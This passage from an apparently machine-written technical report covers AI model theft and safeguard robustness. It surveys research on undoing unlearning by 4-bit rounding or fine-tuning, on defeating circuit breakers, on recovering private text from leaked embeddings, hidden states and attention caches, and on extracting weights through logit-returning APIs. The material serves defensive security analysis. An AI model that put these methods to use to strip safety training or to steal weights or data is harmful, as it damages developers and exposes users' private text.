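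A model with 128 tries could guess the right answer, so the researchers checked by hand the 25 hardest GSM8K questions that the base model had solved. For 24 of them, at least one solution was properly reasoned. The pattern was similar on programming problems, which are much harder to pass by luck because the code has to pass every test. Models distilled from a stronger teacher, however, solved problems their base could not, which fits the steering-vector results.

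The replies mostly use tasks that the base model can't do. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none of a family of programming puzzles in 128 tries each. After reinforcement learning in carefully arranged stages, it solved all of them. If the first result covers all 100 test puzzles, the model failed 12,800 times, which puts its initial success rate below about one in 4,000. That makes it hard to argue that the training only sharpened a skill that someone who stole the base model could already have used.

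Both results can be right. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) controlled the data used at each stage of training. It found real gains at 128 tries only when pretraining had left the task mostly uncovered and the training problems were at the edge of what the model could do. Standard maths and coding tests don't meet the first condition. A February 2026 survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, reports that the current consensus is much the same.

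*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines expanded ability for agents, which work through a task in many rounds. Training expands ability if the trained agent solves at least one problem that the base model can't solve with any number of tries. This definition is too strict to be of much use here. A language model gives nearly every token some tiny probability, so with unlimited tries it would eventually write out any solution by accident, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge. In practice, a thief's chances depend on how many tries they can make and whether they can recognize a success.

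In hacking, a thief with a stolen base model can often check whether each attempt worked and try again. In the 32-step network attack, a base model that gets each step right half the time has a one in four billion chance of completing every step on the first try. If it can try each step ten times, and failed tries don't set it back, the chance is 97%. For a laboratory procedure, finding out whether an answer works may take weeks, so a model that is right one time in fifty is close to useless. A stolen base model is therefore more dangerous in fields where a computer can check the result, and those are also the fields where the thief could most easily do the reinforcement learning themselves.

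### Why rounding brings back removed knowledge

A developer may try to delete dangerous knowledge from a finished model by unlearning. This typically means training the model further to make the unwanted text less likely while keeping its other answers steady. Any checkpoint from before the unlearning still has the knowledge, and the unlearned model often does too.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, applied six unlearning methods to models fine-tuned on BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. Two of the methods severely damaged the models' general knowledge. The other four, which penalize such damage, left an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge in place. Rounding the weights to 4 bits, with no further training, raised that figure to 83%.

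The original model could continue passages from the novels almost word for word, scoring 99.8 out of 100. After unlearning with one of the methods, it scored 13.0, slightly below the 14.3 of a comparison model fine-tuned without the novels, so the unlearning was fully successful by that test. After rounding, the unlearned model scored 75.6, compared with 85.3 for the original and 13.6 for the comparison model. Rounding had recovered 86% of the gap between a model that had studied the books and one that hadn't.

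The 83% figure seems to compare each rounded model with a rounded copy of the original, which had itself lost some knowledge. Compared with the original at full precision, the scores in the results table average about 62%, which is still three times what was left before rounding.

This happens because unlearning barely changes the weights. Its learning rates are often ten or more times lower than in ordinary training, since larger steps would damage the rest of the model. On the 4-bit grid from the earlier example, a weight of 0.42 rounds to 0.40, and it still rounds to 0.40 if unlearning moves it to 0.4201. When nearly every weight rounds to the same value as before, the rounded unlearned model is almost the same file as the rounded original.

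*QUAIL* (Mishra and Mehreen, 2026) measured how much unlearning changed the weights of a 7-billion-weight Llama 2. Unlearning left 83% of the weights unchanged, and the average change was 0.00003, while the steps of the 4-bit grid were about 0.27. The probability that a weight crosses to a new grid point is roughly the change divided by the step, or one in 9,000 here. Consistent with this, over 99.9% of the weights rounded to the same value before and after unlearning. The grid is unusually coarse because it uses one step size for a whole matrix or even the whole model. Formats that give each small group of weights its own step size would preserve more of the changes. At 8 bits, where the step is 16 times smaller, Zhang and colleagues found that the unlearning mostly survived.

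A thief who compresses an unlearned model only to make the file smaller could therefore undo the unlearning without even meaning to.

### Methods that survive rounding

Several groups have since tried to fix this. Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, trained an adapter on a 4-bit base model to make it forget facts about 40 invented authors. With plain gradient ascent, which is ordinary training run in reverse, the model still answered 2.8% of the questions it was meant to forget. Rounding the adapter raised that to 26.2%. With their own method, which simulates the rounding during unlearning, the figure after rounding was 4.4%.

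However, the repaired model answered only 4.5% of the questions it was supposed to keep, compared with 52.1% under gradient ascent, so it had forgotten more or less everything. Khan and Sohel describe a three-way trade-off between forgetting, usefulness and resistance to rounding, and none of the methods they tested achieved all three. Their finding that 8-bit rounding is harmless looks doubtful. One method that had failed to unlearn answered 64% of the forbidden questions before rounding but also scored zero at 8 bits, so the simulated rounding may have broken the models.

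The trade-off doesn't seem to hold in every case. Khan and Sohel saw no recovery at 4 bits when they merged the adapter into the base before rounding. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) recommend the same order in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*. An adapter tolerates a much higher learning rate than the full weights do, so its changes can be large enough to alter the rounded weights. In their tests, the forgetting stayed strong at 4 bits.

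Two other unlearning methods change what the model is trained to do. KUDA (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies the feed-forward layers that contribute most to recalling facts, then trains some of their weights to push the hidden state for the unwanted subject away from its original value. It removes any part of the change that would disturb unrelated text. MASC (Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang, *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, 2026) compares each unwanted token with the model's next-best alternatives and stops training once the unwanted tokens no longer stand out. On the Harry Potter test, this took 65 seconds on one GPU, while SimNPO, an older method, took 44 minutes.

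The table gives each method's score for reciting the novels, and a second score for related knowledge that the model was supposed to keep.

| Source | Method | Original | After unlearning | After 4-bit rounding | Knowledge to keep, before and after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | gradient ascent with a penalty | 99.8 | 13.0 | 75.6 | 66.9, 33.7 |
| Di Gennaro and colleagues | SimNPO | 99.7 | 0.0 | 71.3 | 69.1, 47.8 |
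| Di Gennaro and colleagues | MASC | 99.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 69.1, 65.3 |
| Fang and colleagues | KUDA | 99.6 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 67.0, 62.0 |

MASC did worse on the news articles. It lost more than half of the knowledge it should have kept. Some of the forgotten material came back after rounding, but not enough to reach the level of a model that had never trained on those articles.

Reciting a novel is very different from having a dangerous capability. Fang and colleagues tested something closer with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects related to biological and cyber weapons. KUDA lowered the biology score of an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 from 74.2% to 28.4%, where guessing gives 25%, and rounding to 4 bits didn't restore it. The model's MMLU score fell from 73.0% to 68.9%. That's a good result, but the paper didn't test retraining, which someone with the weights would probably try first.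 Its three attacks were a test for traces of the training data, a special kind of prompt, and rounding.

### What brief retraining restores

Unlearning has held up poorly against retraining. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) reviewed earlier attempts to make models resist tampering and found that fine-tuning for several hundred steps or fewer could consistently undo them.

Their own tests included circuit breaking, one of the more resistant methods, which trains a model to scramble its hidden states when it processes hazardous text. It worked very well before any tampering, but fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles, chosen to be unrelated to the hazardous biology, quickly made it ineffective. The articles can't have taught the model the answers to the weapons-related questions, so circuit breaking must have only blocked access to knowledge that was still in the weights.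 A customer who fine-tunes such a model for an innocent purpose could also remove the protection by accident.

So for now it seems safest to treat a stolen unlearned model as though it still had the knowledge. KUDA and MASC may be exceptions, but someone has to retrain the models to find out.

### Leaving the knowledge out from the start

O'Brien and colleagues instead tried filtering the hazardous material out of the training data. They trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch, using the same architecture as Pythia and 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on the unfiltered text and the others on filtered versions.

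The filter uses a list of specialist terms that a language model drew from about 24,000 biology papers. Documents containing fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, went directly into the training set. A small classifier then checked whether each remaining document was actually about the hazardous subjects. Filtering added less than 1% to the compute used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document containing at least two of the terms, 8.4% of the pretraining documents.

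Always picking the longest answer gets 46% on the WMDP biology questions, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone and also ran a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, and they showed no loss of general knowledge.

The filtered models also substantially resisted retraining, even after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed. That is more than ten times as much retraining as the post-training methods withstood. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia had no effect, as you would expect if there was nothing in the weights to uncover.

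The attack was still small, and took 17 hours on two GPUs, compared with the 147,000 GPU-hours DeepSeek used for R1. If the removed documents were of average length, the filter took out about 42 billion tokens, and the attack put back less than 1% of that amount. A thief with money and a good collection of biology papers could go much further. With filtering, the thief has to teach the model the subject instead of unlocking what it already knows, which is harder but still possible.

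The filtered models could also use hazardous information in the prompt, and they answered well when it included the abstract of the relevant paper. Adding circuit breaking stopped this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper could just read it, so the model may add little in that case. I would worry more about a much stronger model, which might combine many papers in ways their reader couldn't. The experiments can't rule this out because they only covered models with 6.9 billion weights answering multiple-choice questions.

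Filtering training data probably works better for some dangers than others. Hazardous virology has its own vocabulary and makes up a small part of the training text. Hacking draws on the same knowledge as ordinary programming and system administration, so a filter strict enough to prevent it might well ruin the model's ability to program.

Where filtering works, it protects far more files than unlearning can. Unlearning changes one version of the model and leaves the knowledge in every checkpoint saved before it. If the developer filters out the hazardous text before training, the base model, mid-training checkpoints and helpful-only variant all lack that knowledge. If the developer also trains an unfiltered version, for example to sell to vetted biologists, that version needs protection that the others don't.

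## What can be recovered from leaked embeddings and internal activations?

Companies store many of the lists of numbers that a model computes while it reads. A thief who gets them can often recover the text that someone gave the model, sometimes word for word. Recovering some of the model's own ability is much harder, and the cheap copies that researchers have made this way are of search tools.

### From an embedding back to the text

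An embedding model turns a whole text into one list of numbers, called an embedding. Its developers train it so that texts with similar meanings get embeddings that point in similar directions. To make a collection of documents searchable, a company embeds all of them in advance. It then embeds each user's question and returns the documents whose embeddings are closest. Some companies send only the embeddings to an outside database provider and keep the documents themselves.

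Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, showed that this doesn't protect short texts. Their method, Vec2Text, guesses the text and keeps correcting the guess:

1. A small language model, trained on millions of texts and their embeddings, makes a first guess from the stolen embedding.
2. The attacker embeds the guess with the original embedding model.
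3. A second small model takes in the guess, both embeddings and the difference between them, and writes a better guess.
4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 until the guess's embedding stops getting closer to the stolen one.

The first guess for a sentence about a German glass artist had the right name but the wrong birth date and town. The third guess lacked only a comma, and the fourth was exact. In one comparison, 50 rounds of correction recovered 52% of the texts exactly with step 2 and 4% without it.

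*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) applied the same method to newer commercial models. The table gives some exact-recovery rates from both papers, all for attackers who could query the embedding model freely.

| Source | Embedding model | Text | Length | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | GTR (open) | Wikipedia | 32 tokens | 92.0% |
| Morris and colleagues | GTR (open) | hospital notes | 32 tokens | 26.0% |
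| Morris and colleagues | OpenAI ada-002 | web passages | 32 tokens | 60.9% |
| Morris and colleagues | OpenAI ada-002 | web passages | 81 tokens | 8.0% |
| Elaasar and Lopes | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | health-related prompts | 60 to 80 characters | 47.4% |
| Elaasar and Lopes | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Wikipedia | 60 to 80 characters | 14.4% |
| Elaasar and Lopes | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | program code | 60 to 80 characters | 9.8% |

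Elaasar and Lopes used a weaker attack in 2026, with only five rounds of correction and no search among alternative guesses. They recovered just 9.0% of Wikipedia texts from GTR, the model on which the 2023 attack had reached 92%, so their lower figures don't show that newer embedding models are safer. The rate for health prompts may be high because those prompts are formulaic. Training the two guessing models for OpenAI's embeddings took about 308 GPU-hours, which probably cost a few hundred dollars.

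The steep drop at 81 tokens probably has more to do with the attack than with the embedding. An ada-002 embedding has 1,536 numbers, or 24,576 bits at 16 bits each, while 81 tokens need only about 1,400 bits. Kuratov and colleagues fitted 1,568 tokens into one vector, though they built that vector for the purpose. The failed guesses were still close, with an average overlap score of 84 out of 100 at 81 tokens. For biomedical passages of about 127 tokens, the score was 60.

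Leaked embeddings matter for dangerous capability if the embedded documents are hazardous. If a laboratory embeds unpublished pathogen research so that its staff can search it, a leak of those embeddings would reveal part of the research. The leak could also undo some of the benefit of filtering a model's training data, because O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered hazardous questions well once the prompt included the right abstract.

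Partial recovery may not be enough, however. Vec2Text recovered 89% of patients' full names in the hospital notes but did worst on detailed medical terms such as "hypoxic". A technical document with the wrong terms could be useless to a beginner, though an expert might be able to correct it.

### Embeddings from an unknown model

Vec2Text needs access to the embedding model. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) reviews later attacks and finds that they all need either that access or some leaked texts with their embeddings. But *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that needs neither.

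The vec2vec method relies on different embedding models placing the same kinds of text near each other, so their clouds of points have similar shapes even though the coordinates differ. It learns to translate embeddings from the unknown model into those of a known one, using a large set of embeddings from each model, made from different texts. Training favors translations that look like real embeddings from the known model, preserve the distances between texts, and can be reversed to recover the original embedding.

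On text similar to the training text, the translated embedding was closer to its correct match than to any other of the 8,192 candidates 82% to 100% of the time, depending on the pair of text models. On medical records, the range was 1% to 100%, and the 100% scores came from two models built on the same underlying network.

Jha and colleagues then tried to turn translated embeddings back into text. For the best pairs of models, GPT-4o judged that the guesses revealed some information from 80% of a sample of 50 company emails. But the guesses were rough, and an email asking someone to approve an expense report came back as "The upcoming expense statement from YYYY MM Dec". A thief might learn from this that a database is worth more effort, but the text is far less precise than it would need to be to recover a laboratory protocol.

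The method also needs a lot of embeddings. In one test, 50,000 embeddings from the unknown model gave 81% correct matches, while 10,000 gave 1%. A small specialist collection may contain too few for this attack to work.

### Does added noise help?

A company can make text harder to recover from an embedding by adding a small random amount to every number before storing it. Morris and colleagues found that noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 cut the attack's score for matching the original wording to 13% of its previous value, while making search results only about 2% worse. Ten times as much noise made search practically useless.

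They hadn't adapted the attack to the noise, so this trade-off may look better than it is. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) explains why the original attack fails. If the embedding service adds fresh noise to every guess, the comparison in step 3 contains two lots of noise. For an embedding of 768 numbers, the difference between the two has a typical length of 0.39, compared with 1 for a normal embedding. Once the guess is nearly right, the noise is much larger than the remaining error.

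Wang and colleagues used only noisy embeddings to train a small network that removes noise before the guessing starts. This raised the wording score by about 154%. If the same improvement applied to the 2023 test, the attack would recover to about a third of its original score. *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026) reports a better trade-off from concentrating the noise in the numbers that reveal sensitive content. Still, a company with hazardous documents should guard the embeddings as carefully as the documents rather than rely on noise.

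### Hidden states and attention caches

An activation log contains much more data than an embedding because it has a separate list of numbers for every token, often at many layers. For a 1,000-token text, A.X K2's hidden states take up about 60,000 times as much space as one embedding.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that two different prompts almost never produce the same final hidden state. For any two prompts, the difference between their hidden states is a very smooth function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a vanishingly small set of weights. It can't be zero everywhere, because it is possible to construct weights that give the two prompts different hidden states. Random starting weights will almost certainly fall outside the small set, and ordinary training doesn't move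 them into it. The proof assumes exact numbers, but computers round them, so the paper also reports a test of about 5 billion pairs of prompts, which found no pair with matching hidden states.

Their recovery method, SIPIT, works one token at a time. The first hidden state depends only on the first token, so the attacker runs the model on candidate tokens until one reproduces that state. The attacker keeps that token and does the same for the next one. With A.X K2's vocabulary, recovering a 20-token prompt would take at most 3.3 million tries, and usually far fewer because SIPIT tests promising candidates first. It recovered every 20-token test prompt from GPT-2, in 28 seconds on average. It also recovered every 10-token prompt from 4-bit versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

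SIPIT recovers the text someone typed into a model from the hidden states at every position in one layer. The attacker also needs the model itself, so SIPIT is nearly irrelevant to stealing a capability, because anyone who can run the model already has its abilities.

Attention caches have the same weakness. While a model writes, the server stores some of each token's attention results, called keys and values, so it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. Servers often leave this cache unencrypted because encryption would slow them down. In *Shadow in the Cache*, Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) rebuilt real chat prompts from the cache with a similar trial-and-error search. The table shows how closely the rebuilt wording matched the original, where 1 is a perfect match.

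| Model the attacker has | First layer's cache | Middle layer's | Last layer's |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same model (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| the base of a fine-tuned model | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| a different model of the same size | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Luo and colleagues call the attack on the fine-tuned model highly effective, but that is really true only of the first layer. The last row matters more for closed models. A company's leaked caches should be close to unreadable by this method if it trained the model from scratch and kept the weights secret, but they may be quite easy to read if it built its product on public weights.

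The paper also proposes a defence, KV-Cloak, which shuffles the cache and disguises it with secret matrices. It defeated all the paper's attacks and in most cases added less than 1% to the running time. Similar disguises for weights haven't lasted well, though, as ArrowCloak showed. Adding noise is a worse defence. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) found that enough noise to stop its attack on hidden states also reduced the model's MMLU score to chance.

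Activations can expose training data too. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes an attack that reconstructs private fine-tuning data from the activations that computers exchange while training a model together. If that data is hazardous, the activations need protection as well.

### Copying the embedding model

The second kind of loss is the model's ability. A customer can copy much of an embedding model's ability without any leak. Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024), in *Can't Hide Behind the API*, bought embeddings from OpenAI and Cohere for 8.7 million web passages and search queries. They trained BERT, a small public language model, to produce embeddings that pointed in the same directions. The embeddings cost $88 from OpenAI or $68 from Cohere, and training the larger copy cost about $198.

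The table compares the original models with the larger copies. The scores, out of 100, measure how well each model ranks the first ten search results.

| Test | OpenAI | Copy | Cohere | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, similar to the training data | 71.7 | 68.8 | 71.1 | 71.8 |
| Average over varied collections | 52.5 | 46.7 | 52.8 | 47.1 |
| Biomedical questions | 41.0 | 28.4 | 45.7 | 34.9 |

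Tamber and colleagues suspect that Cohere's model was easier to copy because it is itself based on BERT. On the biomedical questions, the copy of OpenAI's model lost about 31% of the original's score and the copy of Cohere's lost about 24%, compared with 11% for each on average across collections. The copies may therefore be weak on the specialist material that matters most here.

There was also very little reason to steal these models, because an openly available embedding model performed about as well. The paper notes that this model, also built on BERT, scored 55.1 on a standard set of search tests, compared with 55.4 for OpenAI's and 55.0 for Cohere's. Later papers such as *RegionMarker* (2025) still describe this kind of copying as quick and cheap, and propose watermarks that would let the owner recognise a copy.

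A copied embedding model can't plan a network attack or explain a synthesis, because it was trained to place texts relative to one another and not to write answers. The embedding of a question lies near those of documents that answer it, but it doesn't contain the answer. The copy can therefore find a hazardous document only in a collection that already has one. It may be most useful to a thief for recovering text from stolen embeddings, since Morris and colleagues suggest that a copy could replace the original model in Vec2Text.

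### Training a student on activations

Activations from a model that writes and reasons could be more valuable, because a student model can learn to match them. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) trained small students to imitate a teacher's hidden states as well as its next-token probabilities. These students did 2 to 3% better than students trained on the probabilities alone. The software saved the teacher's hidden states in a single run, and any number of students could then be trained on them without the teacher. Someone with a leaked log of activations could train students the same way.

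However, those students began as layers copied from the teacher, which an outsider wouldn't have. *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026) avoids the need for copied layers by training a small classifier to read answers from the teacher's hidden states, then training a student of any design on the classifier's predictions. But in Huang and colleagues' experiment, an attacker who could see the vectors leaving the concealed first layers of Llama2-70B still failed to rebuild those layers.

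Log size is another obstacle. One layer's hidden states for A.X K2 take up 14 kilobytes per token, so a log covering 96 million tokens would be as large as the full weights. NVIDIA used about a thousand times that many tokens to repair its halved Nemotron model. *A Study on Hidden Layer Distillation for Large Language Model Pre-Training* (2026) kept the activations of only one teacher layer, partly to save storage.

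If a log records both the inputs and outputs of a weight matrix, a thief with enough examples can recover the matrix with ordinary linear algebra. But for a square matrix, the outputs needed would take up as much space as the matrix, so a thief who can move that much data would do better to take the weights.

Activation logs are most worrying when they record a rare skill and are stored on a less secure system than the weights, such as a research or monitoring server. Logs of a few thousand complete network attacks, for example, might be a useful training set. Even then, much of the value may come from the text of those attacks, which is far smaller than the activations and can be used to train a student model of any architecture.

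## Can weights be recovered by querying an API?

An ordinary customer can recover some of a model's weights through an API if it returns enough of the model's scores along with its text. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the output matrix of two OpenAI models this way for under $20. But that matrix is well under 1% of a large model, and attacks that recover weights deeper in the model need access that ordinary customers don't have.

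### Why the scores reveal the last matrix

The logits are the output matrix W times the final hidden state, a list of h numbers. The vocabulary is much larger than h, so the logits can't all vary independently. In a toy model with three tokens and h = 2, where the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the third logit is always the sum of the first two.

| Prompt | Hidden state (secret) | Logits (visible) |
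|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | (2, 1, 3) |
| B | (1, 3) | (1, 3, 4) |
| C | (3, 4) | (3, 4, 7) |

The logits for C are those for A plus those for B. Every further prompt also gives some mixture of those two sets of logits, so an attacker who sees only the logits can conclude that h is 2.

With a real model, the attacker collects more than h logit vectors and applies SVD. The singular values, which measure the strength of each resulting pattern, drop sharply after about the first h, and the rest are rounding error. For Pythia-1.4B, where h is 2,048, Carlini and colleagues found the drop at 2,047. Their one larger error was for GPT-2 Small, where they found 757 instead of 768 because about a dozen of its directions are too weak to detect at ordinary precision.

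The same logits also give W, with one ambiguity. The logits for A and B, written side by side, form a matrix with rows (2, 1), (1, 3) and (3, 4). This matrix is W × G, where the columns of G are the two secret hidden states. The attacker can't separate W from G, because a model with this matrix as its W and hidden states (1, 0) and (0, 1) for the two prompts would produce the same logits. Carlini and colleagues prove that queries alone can never determine W exactly in a standard transformer, because the earlier layers can always compensate for a change in W.

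### What the attack cost and how much it recovered

No service returned full logit vectors. OpenAI's API returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. A log-probability is the logit minus a number that is the same for every token, so subtracting one log-probability from another gives the difference between their logits. Carlini and colleagues used a large bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five, alongside the token that was already most likely, and then subtracted the bias from the results. At four tokens per query, recovering a full vector for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries.

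| OpenAI model | Hidden width h | Cost of finding h | Cost of the output matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI had given permission for the attack and confirmed that all five widths were correct. The researchers extracted the full matrix only from ada and babbage, where the typical error was under 0.001 after allowing for G. Their estimate of under $2,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo applies to the cheaper of the two versions.

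The largest open model they tested, LLaMA 65B, has a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000. Its output matrix therefore has

8,192 × 32,000 = 262 million weights

which is 0.4% of 65 billion. G has 8,192 × 8,192 entries, or 67 million, so about a quarter of even that 0.4% stays undetermined. For A.X K2, the output matrix is only 0.17% of the model. On its own, it recovers none of the gap between the public baseline and the protected model, because it only turns a finished hidden state into scores.

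An attacker who pays for more queries can narrow the ambiguity further. Most models normalize the hidden state just before the last step, which puts every hidden state on a sphere, and W stretches that sphere into an ellipsoid. Fitting the ellipsoid to enough logit vectors leaves only a rotation unknown, which takes about half as many numbers to describe as G. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) estimates that the queries cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and $16 million for a model with 70 billion weights.

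The fitting is even harder than the querying. Doubling the model's width makes the calculation take about 64 times as long. The estimate for the 70-billion-weight model is thousands of years, a rough extrapolation from models with widths of 256 or less. For LLaMA 65B, all this work would determine only another eighth of the output matrix.

### Why it stops at the last layer

The method works because the model's last layer turns a short list of numbers into a longer one using only multiplication. The feed-forward layer before it takes in and returns lists of the same length, with a nonlinear function in between, and the attacker doesn't know what went in. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the method to these earlier layers.

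*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) argues that a model's outputs don't determine its deeper weights. In one toy model, the inputs used only 8 of 64 dimensions, so 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one matrix (87.5%) could change in ways that altered no output.

Khilar's result rules out an exact copy of a model in which some weights never affect an output, but a thief doesn't need those weights. A copy with different values in those places would do everything the original does. The difficulty is finding the weights that do affect the output.

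Attackers can recover the weights of some small networks by querying an API. The best-known attacks target networks that use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose a network computes 2 × max(0, 3x − 6). Its output is flat until x reaches 2 and then rises with a slope of 6. An attacker who tries many values of x can find the point where the slope changes, measure the slope on each side, and write the network as 6 × max(0, x − 2). They can't tell whether the 6 came from 2 × 3 or from 1 × 6, but the two networks behave identically.

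Attacks on larger ReLU networks recover the weights one neuron at a time. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) explains that the attacker finds a neuron's kinks, uses the changes in slope there to work out its weights up to an unknown scale, and then determines on which side of the kinks the neuron is active.

Carlini and colleagues give several reasons why this doesn't carry over to production language models:

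- Customers send tokens, and there is no token a thousandth of the way from "cat" to "dog", so they can't measure a slope.
- Language models mostly use smooth functions that have no kinks.
- Attention, normalization and the running hidden state complicate the calculation.
- The models are orders of magnitude larger than any network that these attacks have recovered.
- Services return numbers with limited precision.

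Deep networks are hard to extract even when they have no attention layers. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) attacked fully connected networks using privileged access to gradients, hidden activations and the target's parameters. In the deepest hidden layer of their largest artificial network, they recovered no neurons with ReLU and 51 to 57 with a variant called Leaky ReLU.

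### Attacks on the inside of a transformer

Some of these obstacles weakened in 2026. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (Hasan and Vassilev, 2026) uses curvature where older attacks use kinks. A smooth function bends slightly almost everywhere, and each neuron contributes to the bending along the direction of its weights. Different combinations of the outputs mix these contributions in different proportions, so an attacker can search for the set of directions that accounts for all the mixtures.

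Researchers tested weight recovery on small image classifiers built as transformers. With 8,193 queries to one feed-forward block, they recovered the directions of its first-layer weights with an average similarity above 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match. They then fitted the block's remaining weights and put the rebuilt block into the classifier, which gave the same answer as the original on over 92% of images. The rest of the classifier was unchanged, so this is far from rebuilding a whole model.

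The number of queries grows with the square of the block's width, and a block as wide as A.X K2's would take about 103 million queries. The bigger limitation is that the attacker must feed chosen lists of numbers directly into the block and read its raw output, which no ordinary text service allows.

Research on attention has moved quickly too. In January, *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) showed how to recover the weights of a single attention head, in a simplified setting that it describes as having no immediate implications. In August, *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) considered several heads. By November, *Cryptanalytic Extraction on a Single Full Transformer Block with Arbitrary Precision* (2026) presented an attack that recovers working equivalents of all the weights in one complete block, including the attention, normalization and feed-forward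 weights. It also describes other work that separates stacked layers by scaling the input, which a customer who can send only tokens cannot do.

So the complexity of a transformer seems to protect it less than it did in 2024, and its protection now depends more on the interface. A developer could lose that protection by splitting a model between customers' devices and its own servers, because the device would then send hidden states instead of tokens. Hasan and Vassilev mention such split deployments as a possible target for their attack. Rounding the outputs or adding noise may not help much there. Both weakened their attack at first, but changing the step size between queries brought the average similarity back to about 0.91.

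### When the attacker can run the rest of the model

The last layer is much easier to recover exactly if the attacker can compute the hidden states. *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues, 2021) studied text classifiers made by adding a private last layer to the public model BERT. If the company leaves BERT unchanged, the attacker can run it to get the hidden state for any text, query the company's service for its scores on the same text, and solve linear equations for the private layer, with no unknown G. BERT's hidden states have 768 numbers, and 1,536 queries were enough to make a copy that always agreed with the original.

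Fine-tuning BERT together with the new layer made the attack much less accurate, because the public hidden states were then only approximately right. The copies agreed with the original on at most 82% of inputs. Distilling the fine-tuned model first, then solving for the last layer, worked better but improved agreement by at most 4 percentage points over distillation alone.

A thief whose stolen copy lacks only the output matrix is in the same position as the attacker with BERT. For A.X K2, the thief could run the stolen layers on at least 7,168 prompts, get the full logits for each from the service, and solve for all 1.2 billion missing weights. Keeping the output matrix on a separate machine therefore gives little protection if the service exposes logits.

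Someone without the other layers has to train replacements. In *Clone What You Can't Steal*, Gharami, Aluvihare and colleagues (2025) recovered the output matrix of distilGPT-2, a model with 81 million weights, and distilled the remaining layers into a student model. They report that a student of the same depth had a perplexity only 7.3% higher than the original's.

That is weak evidence that the recovered matrix is useful. The original model's perplexity in this test was 1,826, whereas Llama-3-8B scored under 13 in the earlier experiment with missing layers, so the student was close to a model that predicted very badly. The main comparison is also between students of different depths that all use the recovered matrix, so it can't measure how much the matrix contributed. And the attack assumes that each query returns more logits than the model's width, while OpenAI's service returned five.

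### Recognizing a model from its logits

In the toy model, the third logit was always the sum of the first two. A different model would follow a different rule, so the rule identifies the model. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) found that an output from one Pythia checkpoint fitted that checkpoint's rule but not the rules of the checkpoints just before and after it.

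Changes in the signature show what a provider has done to its model. If the logits change but still follow the old rule, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or fine-tuned only the earlier layers. A new rule suggests full fine-tuning. If the rule changes in only a few directions, the provider may have added a LoRA adapter, though Finlayson and colleagues left an efficient test for this to future work.

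They also estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo. The singular values dropped between 4,600 and 4,650, but they guessed 4,096 because widths are traditionally powers of two and faulty outputs could only push the estimate up. They inferred from this width that the model has about 7 billion active weights. The guess of 4,096 is shaky because some models have widths that aren't powers of two, such as babbage-002 (1,536) and A.X K2 (7,168).

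Knowing a model's identity can help a thief more than knowing its width. If a closed product still has the output matrix of a public model, its logits will reveal the match, and the thief will know which public weights to combine with a leaked adapter or an incomplete copy. A developer could use the same test to spot a stolen copy running on someone else's service, but only if the service exposes its logits. Slight fine-tuning of the output matrix would defeat the test.

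### What interfaces expose now

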